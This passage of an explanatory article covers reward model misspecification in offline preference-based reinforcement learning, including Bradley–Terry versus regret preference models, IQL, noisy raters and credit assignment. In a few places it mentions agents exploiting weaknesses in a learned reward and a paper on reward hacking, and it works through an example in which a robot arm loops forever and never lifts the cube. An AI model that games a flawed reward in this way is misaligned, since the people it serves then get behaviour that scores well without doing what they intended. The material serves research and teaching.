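# Reward model misspecification in preference-based reinforcement learning and its effect on IQL and other value-based learners

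## From pairwise choices to a trained policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, from human comparisons. People watch two short recordings of behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from their picks to score each moment of behaviour, and a learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that scores well. Engineers no longer have to write a scoring rule by hand, but the agent's behaviour now depends on the learned one.

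Reward model misspecification is a wrong assumption, in the reward network or in the theory of human choice behind it, that more comparisons of the same kind would not correct. It matters to value-based learners, which estimate how much future reward each action leads to, because they add up the network's scores over many steps. Researchers often use one such learner, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), when the agent has to learn only from previously recorded data.

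### A robot with one leg

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should travel as far to the right as it can without falling over or wasting energy. At every time step, a control program reads the hopper's state $s$ (the position and speed of its body and joints) and picks an action $a$ (how hard to drive each joint). The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, $\pi$. Each action receives a numerical reward, $r(s,a)$. The hopper's designers based the reward on forward speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort. Their function is called the true reward. Preference-based methods have no access to it during training, but researchers use it to score the result.

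A good policy collects a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy chooses every action from there on. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses the rest. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose the hopper is in mid-air, tilting forward, and the value of that state is 60. Swinging the foot ahead has a Q of 64, so its advantage is +4. Leaving the foot behind will probably lead to a fall, so its Q is 45 and its advantage is −15.

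Q and V are tied together by the Bellman equation, where $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Value-based learners use this equation to work backwards from later rewards to earlier decisions, so a mistake in the reward at landing also changes the value of the leap before it.

### Why compare clips at all

A reward for the hopper is easy enough to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, but nobody knows which function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the reward function without achieving what the designer intended. Demonstrations are an alternative, but a person cannot easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints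 and a non-human body should move. Comparisons are easier to provide because the rater only has to recognise better behaviour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced preference-based learning with deep neural networks. Raters compared clips of one to two seconds and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Training was online, so raters judged the agent's newest behaviour as it kept acting, and the reward model and policy improved together. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh feedback also stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

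Offline reinforcement learning gives up that safeguard because the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and never acts during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) pointed out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that this is attractive where running an untrained policy would be costly or dangerous. However, the dataset holds no outcome for an action nobody took. Fujimoto and Gu (2021) explained in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the learner usually overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions and comes to prefer them.

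The clips that raters compare can also come from recorded behaviour. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) asked for comparisons between clips from recordings of a small robot moving between random points in a maze. The robot learned from the answers to circle the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a full lap.

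In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues introduced the offline benchmark that many later papers use. They collected human labels for standard offline datasets, including two for the hopper, and trained every policy with IQL.

### The procedure, step by step

The offline procedure first trains a reward model on comparisons, then uses that model to train a policy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) still describes most preference-based methods as working this way.

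The experimenter starts with a dataset of states, actions and next states, with no rewards, and takes pairs of segments from it. A segment is a short clip of consecutive states and actions. Kim and colleagues drew segments at random, each 100 steps long, which played as three seconds of video. Shin and colleagues looked for pairs on which several reward models disagreed, so that each answer would be more informative.

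A rater watches two clips, segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks one or calls a tie. The label $y$ is 1 if the rater prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 if the rater prefers $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. In the 2023 benchmark, the researchers labelled 500 pairs for one hopper dataset and 100 for the other. Their instructions were to prefer the hopper that landed more steadily, even if the other had gone further, and to decide by distance when the two were about equally steady. Many experiments use no human raters. Instead, a script called the "scripted teacher" adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. These labels are easy to produce, but Kim and colleagues found that they often disagreed with human ones, partly because the script did not account for falls.

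**Fit the reward model.** The reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ is usually a small neural network that takes one state and one action and returns one number. Adding its outputs over a segment gives the segment's partial return. To connect these sums with the raters' picks, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring a segment a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

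$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}$$

Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. (Scoring a segment by its partial return is itself an assumption; the main alternative uses regret, the return a segment loses compared with acting optimally from the same states.) Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

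$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + (1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1]\,\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over the labelled pairs. Suppose the model gives one hopper clip an average reward of 0.52 per step and another 0.50. Over 100 steps the partial returns are 52 and 50, a difference of 2, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip is 88%. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the rater does prefer it and 2.13 if not. In the second case, training pushes the two returns closer together or reverses their order.

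A reward gap of 0.02 per step was enough for a confident prediction. The label covers 200 state–action pairs without indicating which of them determined the choice. The network has to infer this from how states recur in other clips.

The experimenter then relabels the dataset by running the finished reward model on every state-action pair and writing its predictions into the empty reward column. In most papers, the experimenter also rescales the predictions at this point. The result has the same format as any other offline dataset, and nothing in it marks the rewards as predictions, so the learning algorithm uses them as it would real rewards.

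IQL, introduced by Kostrikov and colleagues, estimates Q and V using only actions in the dataset, and sets V close to the value of the better actions recorded in each state. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a larger advantage.

IQL trained with a per-step reward model is called P-IQL. Several papers call the same baseline MR, for "Markovian reward", meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Researchers evaluate the trained policy by running it in the simulator, adding up the true reward it collects, and rescaling the total so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They usually also train IQL on the true reward for comparison.

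Information passes through these steps in one direction. The second stage cannot reveal errors in the relabelled rewards because it has no access to the raters. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, described errors cascading from the reward model into the Q estimates and then into the policy, and attributed much of the variation in final results to this cascade.

### Misspecification, estimation error and non-identifiability

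The hopper instructions contain an example of misspecification. Suppose a rater compares three clips. The hopper travels furthest and lands least steadily in clip A, travels the shortest distance and lands most steadily in clip C, and is in between on both in clip B. The difference in steadiness between A and B is too slight to notice, so a rater who follows the instructions decides by distance and picks A. The rater picks B over C for the same reason. But the difference in steadiness between A and C is obvious, so the rater picks C. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

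Suppose that raters make each of these three choices 70% of the time and see the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three clips the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, and collecting more labels doesn't change this. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved the general result. With unlimited data, minimising the loss yields the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often raters compared it, so when the model is wrong, the learned reward depends partly on which clips the experimenter showed.

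A reward model can also be misspecified because its inputs leave out information that the reward depends on. Kim and colleagues tried to train a hopper to do two backflips in each jump. Training failed with a per-step reward model but succeeded with one that also took the preceding steps as input. A per-step model cannot distinguish the first rotation from the second, because the difference depends on what the hopper did earlier.

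Estimation error is a more ordinary problem, caused by having too few labels and some wrong ones. A hundred labelled pairs are very few for a neural network, and Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. The network may fit chance patterns in the sample and give inaccurate scores to states that no labelled clip covered. More labels reduce this error, at a rate that, according to Pukdee and colleagues, depends on how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the options with one another.

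Non-identifiability can remain even when the fit is perfect. Add 5 to every reward the model gives out. Both hopper clips gain 500, the difference between them is still 2, and every predicted preference stays as it was. The two reward functions are equally good as far as any rater's answers can show. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when such ambiguity is harmless. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would generate and $g(R)$ for what one wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity does no damage if, for the true reward $R^*$ and every candidate $R'$,

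$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward passes this test because it shifts the value of every state equally. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so a positive constant rewards staying upright, a negative one penalizes it, and either can change which policy is best.

A single reward model can suffer from estimation error, misspecification and non-identifiability at once, and each needs a different remedy. Collecting ten times as many labels of the same kind will reduce estimation error but not the other two. Misspecification means that no reward function the model can represent reproduces the raters' choices. If several of these functions reproduce the choices, the reward is non-identifiable, and the experimenter needs some other basis for choosing one.

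### What "unstable" can mean

Researchers often call preference-based methods unstable or high-variance, and they use these words for quite different observations.

The score of an offline-trained policy can swing during a single run. Fujimoto and Gu evaluated such policies repeatedly near the end of training and found that the worst of the last ten evaluations could be far below the rest, so the reported result depended on when training stopped. Policies trained online did not show these swings. The experiments used the true reward, so offline training can produce the swings even without a learned reward model.

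Seed variance is the spread of final scores across runs of the same method on the same task with different random seeds, which determine such things as the network's initial weights. Kim and colleagues ran P-IQL eight times on the hopper dataset with 500 labels and got a mean score of 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. They retrained both the reward model and the policy for each run, so the standard deviation includes variation from both stages. The estimated mean is also imprecise when there are few runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that involves no preference data, the 95% confidence interval extended on average about 40% either side of the mean score with three seeds and 22% with five.

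Task spread is the difference between a method's average scores on different tasks. The same P-IQL baseline that averaged 11.6 on one task averaged 108.3 on a dataset for a two-legged walker. This gap reflects the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the recordings, as well as how well the reward model did. It would be just as large if every rerun gave the same score.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) recommends measuring variation within runs separately from variation across runs, and examining each environment separately before averaging. It also distinguishes the variation between episodes played by one finished policy, which averages out over more test episodes. From here on, "seed variance" refers only to variation between reruns on one task, "task spread" only to differences between task averages, and "swings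 within a run" to variation during a single run.

Hejna and Sadigh reported that their method had lower variance "across seeds and tasks" than P-IQL. That wording is looser than the measurement, which is a standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the tasks. It measures variation between seeds but not between tasks.

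## Choosing a model of how people compare behaviour

Before fitting a reward model, the experimenter has to decide what a rater's choice measures. A rater may prefer one hopper clip because more went well in it, or because the hopper acted more sensibly, regardless of the outcome. These two interpretations often favour the same clip, but where they differ, they imply different reward functions. A low training loss doesn't show which interpretation is correct, because the same fitted numbers can be interpreted either way.

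### Partial return and regret

Most researchers assume that raters go by partial return, which is how the Bradley–Terry formula above scores a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Let $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ be the value, Q and advantage functions of an optimal policy. The regret of a clip adds up what each action gave away:

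$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The clip with less regret is then the likelier pick, where $\mathrm{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^0) - \mathrm{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

An optimal action adds nothing to the sum and any other action adds a positive amount.

The difference is clearest when reward is rare. Suppose a robot in a corridor earns 10 for stepping into the goal and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Two three-step clips start five steps from the goal. In the first, the robot walks towards the goal and ends two steps from it. In the second, it walks away and ends eight steps from it. Both clips have a partial return of 0, so the partial-return model predicts an even split between them, although few raters would hesitate to prefer the first.

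Regret separates the clips. With five steps to go, the best possible return is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. A step towards the goal is optimal, so its regret is 0. A step away leaves the robot six steps from the goal, where the best return is 5.90, so the step's Q-value is 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31 and its regret is 1.25. The next two wrong steps add 1.12 and 1.01, for a total of 3.38. The regret model therefore gives the clip that approaches the goal a 97% chance of being preferred. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used a similar sparse-goal case to argue that partial return misdescribes human choices.

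Partial return leaves out where a clip starts and where it ends. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of the sum cancel, and for a clip of $T$ steps

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so the partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

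The regret model still assumes the logistic form. It also assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour, which becomes less plausible as the task gets harder for them. Finally, it assumes that they judge decisions and ignore luck. For example, a rater who goes by regret marks down the purchase of a lottery ticket even if the ticket wins.

### How well each model predicts real choices

To compare the models on human data, Knox and colleagues needed a task in which they knew the raters' reward function. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants first played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood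 the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

They could then compute the exact partial return and regret of every clip and test which score better predicted held-out choices, fitting only the scale of the reward. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. The regret model therefore assigned a geometric mean probability of about 57% to the choices raters made, compared with about 54% for the partial-return model. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices reliably.

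A second analysis better indicates why. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

With small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 labels, rewards fitted under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under partial return, though both models always did so with 180 or more labels. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced policies worse than random driving.

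Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with new raters in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their main aim was to change how people choose, but each experiment had a control group that they did not try to influence. The table shows how often the control groups chose the clip with the higher partial return and how often they chose the clip with the lower regret.

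| Control group | Raters | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, "Which shows better behavior?" | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery game, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Space-themed game, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

The regret model did best in all three groups. In the second group, the game had displayed and explained the running score, which is the partial return, so any coaching should have helped the partial return model. Still, the research team overlaps with the one that proposed regret, two of the groups are small, and everyone was judging simple grid games whose rules they had just learned. People watching a video of a simulated robot have a much vaguer idea of the best possible action.

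These experiments also leave open why regret fits. When every move has a certain outcome, regret ranks clips exactly as the change in expected return does, which is the reward collected plus the change in the van's expected future reward. Raters could therefore be judging the van's decisions or how promising its final position looks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried one game with random teleports, where the two measures can rank clips differently. They changed the question to steer ten raters towards each model, but neither group moved significantly closer to its intended model.

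### Raters can learn a different rule

How people choose depends partly on what the experimenter tells or asks them. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained raters to compute partial return, the share of choices that matched it rose from 53.7% to 75.5%. Training raters on regret increased the share matching regret from 68.8% to 75.4%. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also moved raters significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, perhaps because raters were already close to regret. On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, raters trained on partial return averaged 4.2, against 6.3 for those trained on regret.

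An experimenter could therefore keep the partial-return formula and teach raters to follow it. But in the same-game experiment, rewards fitted to the partial-return group's labels led to worse driving than rewards fitted to the untrained group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to non-identifiability, meaning that labels can match the assumed model and still leave out information that the policy needs.

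An example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues shows how this happens. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half of the time and otherwise wins some amount. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better action. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5. A rater who always picks the larger partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the labels cannot show which action is better. A rater who goes by regret prefers both gamble clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and neither when it is 9. (Some randomness in the partial-return choices would help, since the frequency of each choice then carries information about the size of the gap.)

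The same paper proves that regret labels identify the best behaviour, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips. A clip has zero regret only if all its actions are optimal. The top-ranked clips therefore contain every optimal action, and any reward function that reproduces the ranking has the same optimal policies.

Partial return remains the standard choice mainly because it is much easier to compute. Regret depends on the optimal values for the current reward function, which change whenever training adjusts the reward. The 2022 study approximated these values on small grids with a library of precomputed policies. Hejna and colleagues called such algorithms brittle and doubted that they would work beyond grid worlds.

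*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret interpretation of preferences to language models. It argues that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine, and it uses negative regret as the training score. The grid-game results support this claim about what feedback means only indirectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most language-model training treats each response as a single decision, and in that setting the differences between preference models largely disappear.

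### Raters with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that the rater knows how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when the rater does not. A rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip takes the robot to the left edge of a grid, and the other takes it towards the treasure. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers the first clip. An algorithm that uses the correct map and interprets the choice as low regret will infer a large reward at the left edge, even though the rater preferred that clip only as a route to the treasure.

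Their alternative scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong, and training fits $r$ and $V$ together. In the example, the mistake about the left edge ends up in $V$, and $r$ still describes the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function describes the rater's goals and the rater ranks clips by how good the imagined continuation would be. The model also covers raters who judge by partial return, since $V$ can be zero everywhere. Fitting a partial-return or regret model to the choices of someone who uses bootstrapped return does not, in general, recover that person's goals.

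This matters most in tasks where people want the machine to outperform them, because raters are least likely to know the optimal policy there. The grid experiments avoided the problem by teaching raters the rules and removing those who failed a test.

### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

If people choose by something closer to regret, P-IQL assumes the wrong preference model, but it still works reasonably well on many tasks. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

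The partial-return and regret models both sum a function $g(s,a)$ over each clip and pass the difference between the two sums through a logistic function. The function $g$ is the reward in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage $A^*$ in the regret model. Training is the same in both cases and finds the $g$ that best fits the labels. So if raters compare clips by regret, the experimenter's "reward model" learns an approximation of $A^*$, and relabelling the dataset with it records advantages as rewards.

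In the corridor, those entries are very different from the true reward. A step towards the goal has an entry of 0, including the final step, whose true reward is 10. Steps away from the goal have entries of about −1. Yet under these entries, no policy has a higher return than walking straight to the goal. This holds in general. To prove it, suppose that the mistaken reward $r'$ is exactly $A^*$.

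1. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative. No reward under $r'$ is positive, so no policy can collect a return above 0.
2. Every state has an action with reward 0. A policy that always takes such an action collects exactly 0, so the optimal value under $r'$ is 0 in every state.
3. By the Bellman equation, the optimal Q under $r'$ is $r'(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = A^*(s,a)$.
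4. The best actions under $r'$ are therefore those with the highest $A^*$, which are the best actions under the true reward.

Both rewards have the same optimal policies. The value of the next state no longer appears in the calculation, so the discount factor does not affect which actions are best.

An offline learner like IQL seldom finds an optimal policy, so it would be useful to know whether worse policies also keep their order. They do, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The advantage can be written as

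$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s)$$

which is the true reward plus the change in optimal value from one state to the next. Over a whole trajectory these changes cancel except for the starting value. Every policy's return from a state $s$ falls by $V^*(s)$, whichever policy it is, and the ranking survives.

This adjustment is called potential-based shaping, and it can make learning easier because the reward for each step already reflects the step's long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a basic value-based method, improved faster on $A^*$ than on the true reward in 100 random grid tasks, as it did on an approximation of $A^*$ fitted to 100,000 simulated regret labels. Hejna and colleagues trained P-IQL on simulated regret labels, arguing by the same reasoning that such labels should suit it.

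A wrong preference model is therefore not harmful by itself. However, the guarantee requires raters who judge by regret and an advantage function without errors. A fitted network may give the best action in some state a value above or below 0, which can push the policy to end episodes too early or never end them. Knox and colleagues warn that their result does not justify trusting the partial-return model. They argue that if one believes the labels reflect regret, it is simpler to skip the second stage and pick the action with the highest learned advantage.

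### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

Partial return also implies that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action and that every step counts equally. Kim and colleagues dropped both assumptions in 2023. Their Preference Transformer scores a clip by

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all steps of the clip up to $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip. In a maze task for a four-legged robot, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, which are the moments one would expect a viewer to notice.

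They compared it with the usual per-step reward model and with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of earlier steps but weights all steps equally. They trained all three reward models on the same human labels and used IQL to train the policies. Each figure is an average over four datasets, with eight runs on each.

| Tasks | True reward | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
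|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and two-legged walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The transformer scored close to the true reward on the hopper and walker, and more than twice as high as the per-step model in the mazes. Access to earlier steps alone doesn't explain these gains, because the LSTM also had that access and did worse than the per-step model on the robot arm.

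It is less clear that the gain comes from a better account of human judgement. The transformer also did well on the scripted teacher's labels, even though those labels fit the simple model's assumptions. Kim and colleagues suggest that history helps the network produce a better-shaped reward even with such labels. The size of the gap between the two models also depends on the implementation. On the hopper dataset with 500 labels, Kim and colleagues reported scores of 11.6 for the per-step baseline and 84.5 for the transformer. Hejna and colleagues used the same human labels with another implementation of the baseline and reported 60.2 and 78.9.

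Replacing the reward model also creates a mismatch with IQL. Suppose the reward model gives the hopper a reward of 1 for a mid-air pose during its second rotation and 0 for the same pose during its first. IQL's Q function receives only the pose and the action, so if the recordings contain both cases equally often, the best it can do is learn the average, 0.5. The weights help to explain the rater's choice during training, but relabelling discards them and writes only $\hat r_t$ into the dataset. A moment that decided the comparison then counts the same as one that hardly mattered if their rewards are equal.

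Kim and colleagues tried the obvious fix, giving IQL the history as well, but scores fell overall. They used ordinary IQL for their main results, so the mismatch was evidently tolerable on these benchmarks, where position and velocity already capture most of the relevant information.

### Noise and disagreement among raters

Under the logistic formula, a rater's chance of making a wrong pick depends only on the gap between the two scores, and all raters are equally sensitive to that gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a uniform 10% rate of random answers.

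Suppose half of the labels come from a careful rater, who chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for twice the true score gap, and half from a careless one, who chooses as it predicts for half the gap. On a pair with a gap of 2, they choose the better clip 98% and 73% of the time, or 86% together. On a pair with a gap of 4, the combined rate is 94%. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these combined rates gives gaps of 1.8 and 2.8. The order is right, but the second gap is only about 1.5 times the first when it should be twice as large. More labels from the same two people would not correct this. The error affects value-based learners because they weigh a large reward later against several small ones now.

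Real raters vary in this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some people to compute regret in one game and then asked them to judge another. These raters found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return. They rated their own ability to compute the score at 4.6 out of 7, while the partial return group rated theirs at 6.0. Experimenters often reduce the noise before training begins. The grid studies discarded every "can't tell" answer, which removes some of the hardest pairs. Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves because they expected crowd workers to be less reliable.

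Pooling labels also assumes that raters want the same thing. Suppose 60% of raters judge the hopper by distance and 40% by steadiness. A clip in which it goes further but wobbles will then beat a shorter, steadier one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model this is a score gap of about 0.4, the same as if everyone agreed that the first clip was slightly better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that preference labels resemble survey responses more than measurements of a fixed inner preference. They cite research on language models in which annotators interpreted the same principles differently, and in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system.

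Using a single rater avoids disagreement between raters but makes the dataset depend on that person's habits. This may have affected one of the results reported by Hejna and colleagues. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning, assumes that people compare behaviour by regret and trains a policy directly on the comparisons. It beat P-IQL on three of the four human-labelled hopper and walker datasets, but on the fourth, a walker dataset with 500 labels, it scored 48.3 and P-IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues learned from the benchmark's creators that one person had labelled this dataset by following rules planned in advance, and they suspect that the labels do not fit the regret model.

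The suspicion is reasonable but untested. The two methods differ in much more than their preference model, since P-IQL learns a reward function and value functions and Contrastive Preference Learning learns neither. Hejna and colleagues also trained a separate network on the 500 human labels to generate many more, and that network's mistakes could have lowered the score. The hopper raters had written rules to follow too, yet the regret-based method did better on both hopper datasets. Nobody can check the labels directly, as the grid studies did, because the walker rater's own reward function is unknown.

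## Fitting the reward model to limited comparisons

The fitted reward can be wrong even if raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the partial returns. Labels apply to whole clips, but IQL needs a reward for every step, including steps in recordings that no rater saw. The reward model has to infer these per-step rewards, and reward functions that fit the labels equally well can imply different behaviour.

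### Which step earned the preference

Credit assignment means working out which steps in a clip account for the rater's choice. Take a robot arm that should lift a cube, and raters who compare clips of two steps. In one clip the arm grips the cube and lifts it. In another it waits for both steps. In a third it lets go of the cube and waits, which raters find neither better nor worse than waiting throughout. Here are two reward functions for these steps:

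| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | 2 | 0 |
| Lift | 0 | 2 |
| Let go | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Both give the grip-and-lift clip a partial return of 2 and the other clips 0. Both therefore predict an 88% chance that a rater prefers lifting to waiting, and they have the same loss on any set of labels for these clips.

Suppose the arm is holding the cube, lifting it ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under reward B, lifting immediately earns 2, while letting go, gripping again and then lifting earns only 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, so the arm should lift immediately. Under reward A, lifting earns nothing, while letting go and gripping again earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The arm can repeat this forever, so the best policy never lifts the cube.

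Training can also end anywhere between A and B. An even split, with 1 for gripping and 1 for lifting, also fails, because lifting earns 1 while endlessly letting go and gripping earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.7. The arm lifts only if gripping receives less than about 0.35 of the 2 points. Adding a clip in which the arm grips the cube and then waits would help, because its partial return is 2 under reward A and 0 under reward B. More labels for the existing clips would not help.

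Shorter clips make credit assignment easier because they contain fewer steps, but Knox and colleagues suspect that labels for longer clips carry information about more unusual and complex combinations of events. Clip length also interacts with the choice of preference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used whole trajectories because partial return describes choices between short clips poorly. This made credit assignment harder, which the paper suggests caused some of the noise in its results.

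Hejna and Sadigh kept the benchmark's 100-step clips but trained the reward model on random 64-step windows from them, reusing the label for the whole clip. This adds some wrong labels, because a window may leave out the moment that decided the choice. The windows still helped P-IQL a great deal on the hopper. With them and more careful tuning of the reward model, P-IQL averaged 70.2 on the dataset where Kim and colleagues had reported 11.6, using the same human labels. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a few expert demonstrations to the preference pairs and uses similarity to them to judge which steps matter.

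### A few hundred labels for a whole dataset

Coverage is the extent to which the labelled clips include the states and actions that the policy learner will need rewards for. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, 500 comparisons of 100-step clips cover at most 100,000 steps, and 100 comparisons cover at most 20,000. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons of 200-step clips, which cover at most 800,000 of the 5 million steps in each dataset, or 16%. The rewards for the remaining steps depend entirely on how the network generalises. The labels also provide little information about the steps they do cover, because each choice between two 200-step clips conveys at most one bit about 400 steps, ties aside.

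Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated what it costs to have one label per trajectory in place of a reward at every step. They first considered labels that report a trajectory's total reward, possibly with noise. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, their algorithm needs a number of trajectories of the order

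$$n \approx \frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state at a given step and how often the recordings do. If the best policy relies on a move that is ten times rarer in the recordings, $C$ is at least 10. Doubling the length of the trajectories multiplies the requirement by 16, or by 4 if the tolerated error grows in proportion to the length.

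The requirement is larger by a factor of $H$ than for learning from per-step rewards. Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor, using a task with only two actions, no randomness in the transitions and good coverage. The factor must therefore come from combining many rewards into one number. For pairwise preferences, they proved a guarantee with the same dependence on $H$ and $C$. These results assume that the model can represent the true reward and that every trajectory has a label, so they describe a more favourable case than the benchmarks.

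Yang and colleagues used a task with poor coverage, in which a point moves through a maze of four rooms. The recordings start in the top-left room and mostly stay there. In this comparison, OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, trained IQL on the average of three reward models. It scored 558 when the goal was in the top-left room and 53 when the goal was in the bottom-right room. The reward model was probably not the only cause of the difference. A method that received true rewards for 10,000 steps also dropped, from 490 to 236, because the policy learner needs recordings of the bottom-right room as well.

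### When to stop training the reward model

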